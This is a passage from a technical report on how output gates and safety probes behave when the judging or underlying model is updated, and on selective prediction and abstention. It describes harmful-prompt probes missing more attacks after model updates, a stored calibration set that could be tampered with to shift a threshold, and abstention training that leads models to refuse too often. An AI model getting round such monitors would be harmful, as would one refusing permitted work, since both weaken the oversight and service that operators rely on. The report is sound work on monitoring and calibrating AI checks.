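The next table gives the results for the real judges. Changes in the average are in standard deviations of the scores. The gap between clean and flawed proposals is measured on 48 test items that Zhang and Yang call anchors. The other columns use a separate pool of 220 proposals (300 for Mistral). Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated.

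| Upgrade | Change in average score | Gap between clean and flawed proposals | Rank agreement | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 | 59% |

Only Gemma's newer judge was stricter on average, and by so little that the true change could be zero, although operators often expect newer judges to be stricter. In two later comparisons, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than its smaller one.

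For Qwen, the main change was in the origin. The 37% turnover in its top 30% looks alarming, but much of it is noise, because these judges give somewhat different scores each time. When the same Qwen version scored the pool twice, 24% to 29% of its top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang attribute 12 points of turnover to the Qwen upgrade itself, 35 to Gemma's and 14 to Mistral's. (The last two figures don't follow from the table. They seem to come from a recount in which turnover ranged from 34% to 52%.)

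The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals differently. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. These changes nearly cancel in the average. They seem to be an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. An operator could reasonably want this upgrade, but the old threshold's error rates would no longer apply.

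The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so the 59% turnover in the selection mostly reflects how the ties are broken. For comparison, picking 30% of the proposals at random would change 70% of the selection on average.

The new Mistral judge could still assess the proposals. It wrote specific comments on each one and listed more defects for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones, but its final scores no longer reflected these differences. Changing the sampling temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) didn't help, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced the share of anchors given the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. The same upgrade didn't make scores collapse onto one value when the judges reviewed code, so an operator has to test a new judge with the prompt and kind of output used in deployment.

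### Why recalibration repairs only a moved origin

To recalibrate after an upgrade, the operator fits a function that converts scores from one version's scale to the other's. If every score has risen by 2, the operator can subtract 2 from each or raise the threshold by 2, and the gate will make the same decisions as before.

Rescaling the new scores with an increasing function doesn't work if the order has changed. In the six-output example, the new scorer puts D above B, and any increasing function keeps it there. A percentile cut doesn't help either, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Taking the top half keeps coverage at three outputs but still selects A, C and D. Holding coverage fixed can also hide the problem, since a jump in coverage is often the first sign that something has changed.

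The same limit applies to real upgrades. Zhang and Yang fitted the best straight line from old scores to new ones on the whole pool. For both Qwen and Gemma, the line explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual scores changed. Much of that variation was noise for Qwen, whose score changes correlated at only 0.25 between two rounds of scoring. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so most of the variation was real, but the line didn't capture it. Giving both versions the same list of facts about each proposal also closed little of the gap.

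A gate doesn't have to reproduce its old decisions. If the new judge ranks outputs at least as well as the old one, the operator can score a labelled calibration set with the new judge and use the results to choose a new threshold. This doesn't work if the new judge's scores have collapsed.

### A 200-call audit and its limits

Zhang and Yang propose a cheap test to run before switching judges. Both versions score a few dozen anchors, chosen to include clean, flawed and ordinary items, for a total of about 200 calls. The operator then asks, in this order:

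1. Does a single score cover more than half of the items, or is the gap between clean and flawed items below 0.30 standard deviations? If so, don't deploy the new judge.
2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's ranking agrees with its own on a second run? If so, rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Do more than 10% of the items cross the acceptance threshold? If so, recalibrate.

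They fixed the cut-offs and then tried the audit on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. Both results showed no collapse and indicated a need for recalibration. They checked this for the GPT pair on the pool of 220 proposals, where recalibrating reduced disagreement between the two versions' decisions from 33% of items to 19%. The diagnosis was therefore useful, but the anchors had badly understated the problem, since only 12.5% of them had crossed the threshold. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift, at 0.30 standard deviations instead of 0.11.

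These trials didn't test the second question. Its rule, taken literally, would have classed the GPT upgrade as a change of order, because rank agreement on the anchors was 0.85 between versions, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 within each version. It would have classed the Qwen upgrade the same way. The rule probably needs a margin, or operators will rescore everything after almost any upgrade.

The gap between clean and flawed items was also an unreliable sign of collapse. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, the gap flagged Mistral only 51% of the time, even though the model's share of identical scores was far beyond the limit for that measure. They also have not tested the audit in the field on a switch to another company's model. In their data, such switches changed 40% to 77% of the items in the top 30%.

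A few dozen anchors are also too few to check a low error rate, such as 1% false rejects.

### Version drift in peer review

Commercial models can shift much more than these open ones. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as acceptance, so the decision works like a gate's even though the papers aren't AI outputs.

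Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers. Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 10% of them. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. On 60 papers, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Hydrogen reduced acceptance from 68% to 15%.

Replacing the model changed the ranking of papers much less than the acceptance rate. Guo also asked each model to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On a separate set of 57 papers, the estimates from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, while the models' acceptance rates differed by 44 points.

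In these estimates, each version in the table has a percentile cutoff that separates the papers it rated 3 from those it rated 2, with almost no exceptions. The acceptance shares come from a sample of 24 papers.

| Version | Implied cut (percentile) | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.5 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.5 | 17% |
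| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 62.5 | 8% |

The higher cut explains only part of the drop in the Opus line. Opus 4.8 accepted 54% of the papers and Opus 5 accepted 17% with the same cut, because Opus 5 placed the papers lower. The two Gemini models also have nearly the same cut, but their median percentile for the same papers fell from 75 to 56.5.

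Guo traced much of the change to the written critiques. Each Opus version rated critiques by both versions, with all scores removed from the reviews. Replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with an Opus 5.5 critique of the same paper lowered acceptance by 35 points on average. After another model rewrote the critiques in a neutral format, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol judged similar shares of these weaknesses to be supported by the paper, 83% and 87%. Opus 5.5 was finding more faults as well as applying a different threshold for acceptance.

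Stating the desired acceptance rate in the prompt didn't make the versions accept papers at similar rates. When Guo told them that roughly the top 30% of papers should receive a 3 or 4, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

When each Opus version accepted its own top 30% of papers, their decisions matched on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with the raw ratings. Each version accepted 17 papers, but only about 12 were the same. These percentile cuts made no clear difference to how well the decisions matched the human reviewers' initial ratings. ICLR announces its decisions on December 16, 2026, so nobody can yet say which version predicts them better. Guo recommends fixing the model version and checking any threshold against human decisions for each new version.

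### When the model beneath a probe changes

A scorer's behaviour can change even if the scorer itself doesn't. A probe takes a larger model's activations as input, so updating that model changes the probe's input. The hallucination detectors in CHORD dropped to near chance when moved to an unrelated model. After an update to the same model, a probe can still rank outputs well, but its existing threshold may be wrong.

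In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to recognise harmful prompts. The probes score users' prompts, not the model's outputs, and a high score means harmful, so a false alarm is a harmless request that the system would block. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold.

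Researchers tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates were tested on two datasets, giving 18 test cases. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 cases and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, so a monitoring rule set to trigger on a 0.05 drop in AUROC, or on a value below 0.70, never triggered.

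Eight of the 10 increases came from the first group of nine cases, mostly updates from a base model to a version trained to follow instructions. The second group contained later training steps and new releases, which are closer to what an operator would install. In that group, the rate at least doubled in two of nine cases and fell sharply in one. Shire and Kim caution that the groups also differ in how the models process the prompts.

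The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell in only one case, but this was the more dangerous failure because the probe missed more of them. After Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from v0.1 to v0.2, the share fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. An update then changes every score in the same way:

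| Change to every score | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| Add 1.3 | 0.92 | 15% | 83% |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Multiply by 1.3 | 0.92 | 4% | 58% |

AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores does, but both distributions shift or stretch relative to the fixed threshold of 2.33. Strict thresholds are especially sensitive because they sit in the tail of the distribution, where a small shift can change a rate many times over. With a looser 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 cases.

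### Checking and resetting a threshold without new labels

Shire and Kim's check uses the stored harmless prompts that originally set the threshold $T$. The operator runs them through the updated model and computes the mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ of the new scores, to compare with the old values $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-alarm rate has changed by a factor of about

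$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example where every score rises by 1.3, $G$ is about 15.

Across 156 combinations of an update and a layer of the model, the check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. The AUROC rule flagged 2%. An operator who has the stored prompts can instead count how many score above the threshold before and after the update. This did about as well as the formula, flagging 94% and clearing 89%, and it doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed.

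The problem can be fixed by resetting the threshold so that it again flags 1% of the same prompts. In the nine cases of the first group, this brought the false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting the threshold doesn't restore detection. Where false alarms had reached 15%, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. Resetting also requires the operator to keep the prompts themselves, not only their old scores, and the prompts must come from the same population as current traffic. The operator must protect the stored set from tampering, because anyone who can add prompts to it can move the threshold.

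If a probe scores a model's outputs from the model's own activations, updating the model changes both the activations and the outputs. Rescoring old outputs shows only the effect of the changed activations, so the operator would also need labelled outputs from the updated model.

### What providers tell their customers

Operators who use a hosted scorer may not control when it changes. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, scores text and images for categories such as hate and violence. In its guide to the endpoint, OpenAI says it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and warns that customers' policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time", but it doesn't explain how to recalibrate them.

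Customers can avoid surprise upgrades by requesting a dated version. OpenAI's API reference, *Moderations*, lists omni-moderation-2024-09-26 as an alternative to the "latest" label. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives test results from this version's release in September 2024, reporting the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. Like AUROC, this measure covers all thresholds at once, so customers can't use it to work out the error rates at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8.

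That version also changed what the scores mean. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the company calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood that content belongs to a category. A customer who had tuned a threshold on the previous model had no reason to expect it to work on the new one.

Google Cloud numbers the versions of Model Armor, its filter for prompts and responses, and lets customers choose which one to use. Its *Model Armor filter version history* says version 4, released on November 12, 2026, has "higher recall for conversational inputs at a lower false positive rate", but gives no figures. An earlier Google Cloud entry says the filter for prompt injection and jailbreaks switched to a new model in May.

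In *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, AWS advises existing customers of its video moderation service to call the new version through a separate software kit and review the updated labels and confidence scores. This is sensible because AWS can't know how many decisions will change for each customer's threshold and videos.

Unless a scorer's version is fixed, the same text can receive a different score after an update. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an experiment that rescored text from GPT-3 with a later version of Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, although only the scorer had changed. A gate with a fixed toxicity limit would have become more lenient.

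Perspective API's customers now have to find another scorer. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will close after December 31, 2026, and won't offer direct migration support. Customers should save its scores on a labelled set before it closes, because afterwards they can't compare the old and new scorers on fresh outputs.

### A re-validation procedure

No single number detects all of these failures. Before switching scorers, or updating a model that a probe reads, an operator can take these steps:

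1. Store a labelled set of outputs in full, including some that the gate withheld, and fix the scorer's version if the provider allows it. If not, rescore part of the set every day. A sudden change reveals an unannounced update.
2. Score the set twice with the old version and twice with the new one. The differences between two runs of the same version measure noise, which could otherwise look like a change of order.
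3. Look at the distribution of the new scores. If most outputs share one score, or good outputs barely outscore bad ones, the scores have collapsed. Keep the old scorer, or change the prompt and start again.
4. Compare the two versions' rankings, allowing for the noise from step 2, to detect a change of order. Then compute each version's AUROC on the labels to see which order is better.
5. Apply the old threshold to the new scores and count false accepts and false rejects. This detects a moved origin, which AUROC misses. To check a 1% false reject rate, use at least 1,000 good outputs, so that a doubling means about 20 errors instead of 10.
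6. Choose a new threshold if necessary, and test it on labelled outputs that played no part in choosing it. Check important groups separately, such as languages or subjects. This detects a threshold that looked good by luck, as well as shifts that cancel in the average, as Gemma's did.
7. Run the new gate alongside the old one on live traffic without letting it act, and label a sample of the outputs on which they disagree. This detects a stored set that doesn't resemble real traffic, which is how an audit can find 12.5% disagreement when the true figure is 33%. If the generator is changing too, use the new generator's outputs.

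The last step needs relatively few labels, because the two gates' errors can differ only on outputs where their decisions differ. Suppose they disagree on 90 of 1,000 outputs. The old gate alone would release 70 of these, 50 good and 20 bad, and the new gate alone would release 20, 15 good and 5 bad. Switching to the new gate would therefore release 35 fewer good outputs and 15 fewer bad ones. That is worthwhile if a false accept is nine times as bad as a false reject, but not if the two are equally bad.

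## How gates compare with selective prediction and abstention

Researchers in selective prediction worked out when a classifier should decline to answer decades before anyone put a gate on a language model. They have exact results about the best rule for declining and about error rates on future cases. These results apply only partly to deployed gates, because the results assume that each question has a clear right answer and gets one attempt, and that the mix of cases stays the same over time.

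### From Chow's reject option to guaranteed error rates

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may refuse to classify an input. If a misclassification costs 1 and a rejection costs $\varepsilon$, the system should find the most probable class and reject the input if that class has a probability greater than $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The cost rule for gate thresholds is a version of this "reject option".

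Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. Suppose raising $\varepsilon$ from 10% to 11% makes the system accept another 2% of inputs. Each of those has a 10% to 11% chance of being wrong, so together they add about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. Adding up the increases from all such steps gives the total error rate without any labelled examples.

Both results hold only when the probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Uber similarly uses separate thresholds for different kinds of review comment.

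El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how many cases a classifier can answer if it must never be wrong. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits the training examples and answers only where all the rules agree. For example, suppose a medical test is positive above some unknown level, and the training data includes a negative case at 3 and a positive case at 5, with nothing in between. The true level lies between 3 and 5, so the strategy answers below 3 and above 5 and declines to answer in the middle.

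When a classifier must avoid all errors and has a finite set of candidate rules, the share of cases it declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many rules, there may be no useful guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which any such linear classifier has to decline everything. Avoiding all errors this way also requires noise-free labels and a true rule among the candidates. A gate on summaries or code reviews meets neither condition, since people disagree about which outputs are good.

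Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allowed a small error rate instead and applied selective classification to trained image classifiers. They used the classifier's highest class probability as its confidence and searched a labelled sample for a loose threshold whose error they could bound. The search halves the range at each step, so with 5,000 examples it tests only 13 thresholds and needs little correction for multiple tests.

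On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of the test images when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline to answer, with the error limit set at 1% with 99.9% confidence, it answered 78.6% of the images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

This guarantee applies only to answers that are either right or wrong and, like the guarantees for gates, it fails if the population of cases changes. It holds regardless of the quality of the confidence score, but a poor score lowers coverage or leaves no threshold that meets the limit.

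An operator can specify a penalty for each rejection, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best rule in all three cases ranks the inputs by expected loss and answers those below a cut-off. If many inputs tie at the cut-off, the rule may have to accept a random share of them to make full use of the error or coverage limit. Random acceptance could help with LLM judges that give most outputs the same few grades. An operator who finds a cut-off of 8 too loose and 9 too strict could release every output graded 9 or above and a random half of those graded 8.

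### A risk–coverage curve from ten answers

Selective risk is the error rate among the answers that a system releases:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all answers scoring at least } \tau}.$$

The risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the threshold falls and coverage rises. Here it is for ten invented answers, sorted by score:

| Threshold | Answer at this score | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
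|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.94 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.86 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.81 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.74 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.58 | right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

An operator who tolerates a 20% error rate can answer 60% of the questions, but lowering the limit to 10% reduces that to 30%. The curve jumps because a single wrong answer with a confidence of 0.86 raises the error rate from 0% to 25%.

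The average of the last column is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is 0.19 here; lower is better. With the same six right and four wrong answers, a perfect ranking would score 0.11 and a random one about 0.40. Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on how often the generator is right, and mistakes near the top of the ranking raise it most. Both summarize performance across all thresholds.

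### Three ways to decline

A system can decline to answer because the generator's outputs look uncertain, because the generator learned to decline, or because a separate scorer rejects the answer.

| | Threshold on the generator's uncertainty | Model trained to abstain | Separate learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | How much the generator's answers vary, or how probable it found its own wording | Whether answering would have earned more reward in training (often there is no visible score) | Whether the people or tests behind the labels would accept the output |
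| Information it uses | The generator's probabilities, or several samples | Whatever the generator's network contains, including its reasoning | The output, plus anything the operator supplies, such as source documents or test results |
| What a rejection does | The system withholds the answer or looks for more information | The reply itself declines, wholly or in part | The system withholds the answer, retries or escalates |
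| Who can change the threshold | The operator, at any time | The developer, by retraining (and users to some extent, by prompting) | The operator, at any time |

Uncertainty scores need labels only for setting the threshold. But a generator can be consistently wrong, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* points out that a threshold on such a heuristic score doesn't by itself guarantee any error rate.

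When a score is low, a system can look up more information instead of abstaining. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a system looked up documents only when the model's confidence was low. It made 58% of the possible lookups and got 95% of the available accuracy gain on TriviaQA's factual questions.

A model trained to abstain can withhold part of an answer, whereas an all-or-nothing gate must accept or reject the whole answer. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) train models to write only the content they are confident about. Such a model could give the first three steps of a proof and stop there if it isn't confident about the fourth.

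The main known side effect of this training is that models decline too often. In their survey of abstention research, *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that fine-tuning models on examples of declining improves abstention but also makes them mistakenly refuse more often. They also found that researchers disagreed about whether a model that learns to abstain on one subject will do so on others.

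Some systems combine these designs. A probe reads the generator's activations but learns from correctness labels, as a separate gate does. A generator can also learn to state its confidence in each answer, while the operator chooses the threshold. Google's program-repair system decides whether to decline before it writes anything.

### Adding a correctness probe to an uncertainty score

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a learned score catches the errors that an uncertainty score misses. The study used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, and three question sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (on biomedical research) and MedicalQA.

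Their main uncertainty score was semantic entropy. The model answers the same question ten times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

The entropy is 0 whenever a model gives the same answer ten times, even if the answer is wrong. With Qwen on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers shared this score. The probe, which predicts from the model's activations whether the answer will be correct, gave those answers different scores. AUROC was 0.844 for entropy, 0.888 for the probe and 0.910 for a combination of the two.

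Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only five of the twelve pairs of model and question set, and improved the risk–coverage curve in seven. All three question sets improved on both measures for Qwen, and none did for Llama. On MedicalQA, Ministral's AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.628. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

Phillips and colleagues also set thresholds for error targets from 5% to 30% and measured how far the actual error rates were from those targets. The combination came closer to the targets than semantic entropy did in five of the twelve pairs.

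The probe helped more when added to an uncertainty score that takes less compute, the average probability of the words in a single answer. It raised AUROC in ten of the twelve pairs. But the probe alone did about as well as the combination, so the uncertainty score contributed little. An operator with enough compute to generate ten samples per question should test whether a probe helps their model before adding one.

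### Training models to rank their own answers

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model for correct answers and gives nothing for wrong ones, so the model is never penalized for guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state a confidence $s$ with each answer and subtracts the squared error of that confidence from the reward. A wrong answer then earns −0.81 if stated with 90% confidence and −0.01 if stated with 10% confidence.

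That reward improves calibration, but a threshold depends on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The RLSR method in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards this ranking directly. It pools 1,536 answers to 48 questions and sorts them by stated confidence. It then rewards each correct answer by a weight that increases with its rank, and penalizes each wrong answer by the same weight. For an answer more confident than a share $\beta$ of the pool, the weight is approximately $-\ln(1-\beta)$, which is 0.7 at the median and 3.0 at the 95th percentile. A mistake at the 95th percentile is therefore penalized about four times as much as one at the median.

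Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On similar questions, the most confident tenth of the model's answers was 66.0% correct, compared with 53.5% for the version trained with the calibration reward. The first model was therefore better for gating, even though its confidence scores were less accurate as probabilities, with a calibration error of 24 points compared with 5.

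On other subjects, the trained model's most confident tenth of answers was 62.0% correct, a small gain over the original model's 59.1%. Training on correctness alone lowered the figure to 52.6%, and *Know When You're Wrong* likewise found that two common methods of reinforcement and preference learning made a model's confidence less reliable. Improving a model's answers can therefore make its confidence less useful for gating.

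Luo and colleagues also simulated a high-stakes deployment. They used 1,272 medical exam questions to choose a confidence threshold, aiming for 75% accuracy, and applied it to another 1,273. The RLSR model answered only 38 of those questions (3.0%) and got 8 wrong, for an accuracy of 78.9%. With so few answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 35%, well above the 25% that the target allows. The threshold was already 1.0, the highest confidence the model can state, so the operator couldn't make it stricter.

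*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) introduces CARE, a method that trains models to meet a chosen error limit. For each batch of 384 answers, CARE finds the confidence threshold that gives the most coverage with, for instance, at most 5% errors among the accepted answers. It then rewards correct answers above the threshold and wrong ones below it, and penalizes wrong answers above and correct ones below. It also rewards the model for using many different confidence values. Otherwise models tend to give only a few round numbers, and if 6% of the answers at the highest value are wrong, no threshold can meet a 5% limit.

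The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's coverage at 5% error. The separate classifier is a second model, fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is correct, so it is a learned gate.

| Trained on | Tested on | Calibration reward | CARE | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% | 33.6% |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | 4.9% | 15.9% | 1.5% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% | 14.2% |
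| HotpotQA | Other subjects | 12.3% | 23.6% | 6.0% |

These are best-case figures because the threshold is chosen using the test answers' own labels. An operator has to choose it in advance, and would either get less coverage or sometimes exceed 5%. Results also varied by model. With the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, CARE reached only 0.7% coverage on mathematics but 58.2% on HotpotQA.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested their own adaptation of RLSR. On mathematics, it had no coverage at 5% error, and its AURC was worse than the calibration reward's. Luo and colleagues found the opposite ranking. The adaptation may differ from the original in ways that matter, but an operator can't assume that either ranking will hold for their model.

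### How often models decline unaided

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures how often models guess on difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the firm's October 2026 results and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in its November results.

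These rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Selective risk is the share of all the answers it gives that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 400, it gives 16 wrong answers and has a selective risk of 2.6%. The second guesses wrongly on 59%, which adds up to 236 wrong answers and a selective risk of 28%.

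The measure also doesn't account for excessive caution, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Argon has the lowest rate, but Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have the three highest scores on the firm's overall index, which rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones.

Models have improved quickly, and their guessing rates can change a lot between versions. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, published when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, gives that model's rate as 88%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra guesses somewhat more than GPT-6 Astra. An operator who relies on the model to decline gets a new operating point with each upgrade and has no threshold to reset.

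Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. With a probability $q$ of being right, answering has a positive expected score when

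$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } q > t.$$

A wrong answer loses 3 points with a target of 75% and 9 points with a target of 90%. This puts Chow's rule in the prompt, so a user can set the threshold without retraining the model.

Giving a model a number only works if the model can judge its own chances and follows the instruction. Moon's small models declined about nine in ten questions when simply offered the option to abstain, so a model won't necessarily act on the number it is given. Training may help. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics to decline when unsure. After training, its calibration error on factual questions was about as low as that of the leading models at the time.

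### What carries over to gates

The most useful practice to borrow from selective prediction is reporting errors together with coverage, which is missing from the published figures on AI code reviewers. A risk–coverage curve from a few hundred labelled outputs, including withheld ones, would show how a stricter or looser threshold changes both, and would let outsiders compare two scorers at the same coverage.

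Gates can also use the cost-based thresholds and confidence bounds of selective prediction, provided that someone can label each output as acceptable or not. For open-ended work such as summaries, the bound limits how often the labellers would object, which may differ from how often the output is wrong. If two careful reviewers disagree about 10% of summaries, a guarantee of 1% errors depends on which reviewer's judgments were used as labels.

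The training methods are harder to transfer. RLSR needs answers that a program can check, and Luo and colleagues exclude open-ended writing and long conversations from its scope. Phillips and colleagues tested only short answers. Semantic entropy is also hard to apply to long outputs, since ten good essays on a topic may all differ in meaning.

When a system retries rejected answers, the curve no longer describes what users receive. In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.74 releases six answers, one of them wrong. If the system keeps retrying the other four questions until something passes, coverage rises towards 100%. The resulting error rate depends on the retry ceiling for each question and can't be read from the curve.

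Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound holds even if the scorer was trained on another population, as long as the labelled sample comes from current traffic. But the operator can lose nearly all coverage, as happened when the separate classifier trained on mathematics was applied to other subjects.

### Whether trained abstention will replace outside gates

One argument for replacing the gate with the generator's own confidence estimate is that the generator has more information. It can use its own reasoning and whatever its network encodes about its reliability on a subject, while an outside scorer often receives only the finished text. This approach also avoids the need for a separate classifier, which Rodriguez and Rohrbach estimate doubles the computation. In their tests, CARE had more coverage than the classifier in all four comparisons, with the largest relative advantage on unfamiliar subjects.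 The guessing rates of Google's models fell from 88% to 4%, which suggests that large developers can also train models to abstain instead of guessing.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. CARE replaces the scorer but keeps the gate, since someone still has to choose a threshold and withhold answers that score below it. It was compared with a single classifier that had the same narrow training, and on mathematics the two had nearly equal areas under the risk–coverage curve (0.125 and 0.128). Neither Luo and colleagues nor Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested a stronger judge that could read source documents or run code.

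A separate check can help because some mistakes don't show up in the model's own uncertainty, such as the zero-entropy wrong answers in the Qwen tests. A check that uses new information can catch such mistakes, as when Google's tests reproduced a data race and rejected patches that failed to fix it. The operator can also tighten a separate gate in minutes after an incident, without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

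But a second scorer doesn't necessarily add information. The probe made semantic entropy worse at ranking answers in seven of twelve cases, and the separate classifier was nearly useless on unfamiliar subjects. A judge with the same knowledge gaps as the generator will accept many of the generator's errors.

Better abstention also reduces what a gate can contribute. Take the two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and add the gate from earlier sections, which passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones:

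| Guessing rate | Wrong answers without the gate | Wrong answers with it | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 236 | 47 | 60 |
| 4% | 16 | 3 | 60 |

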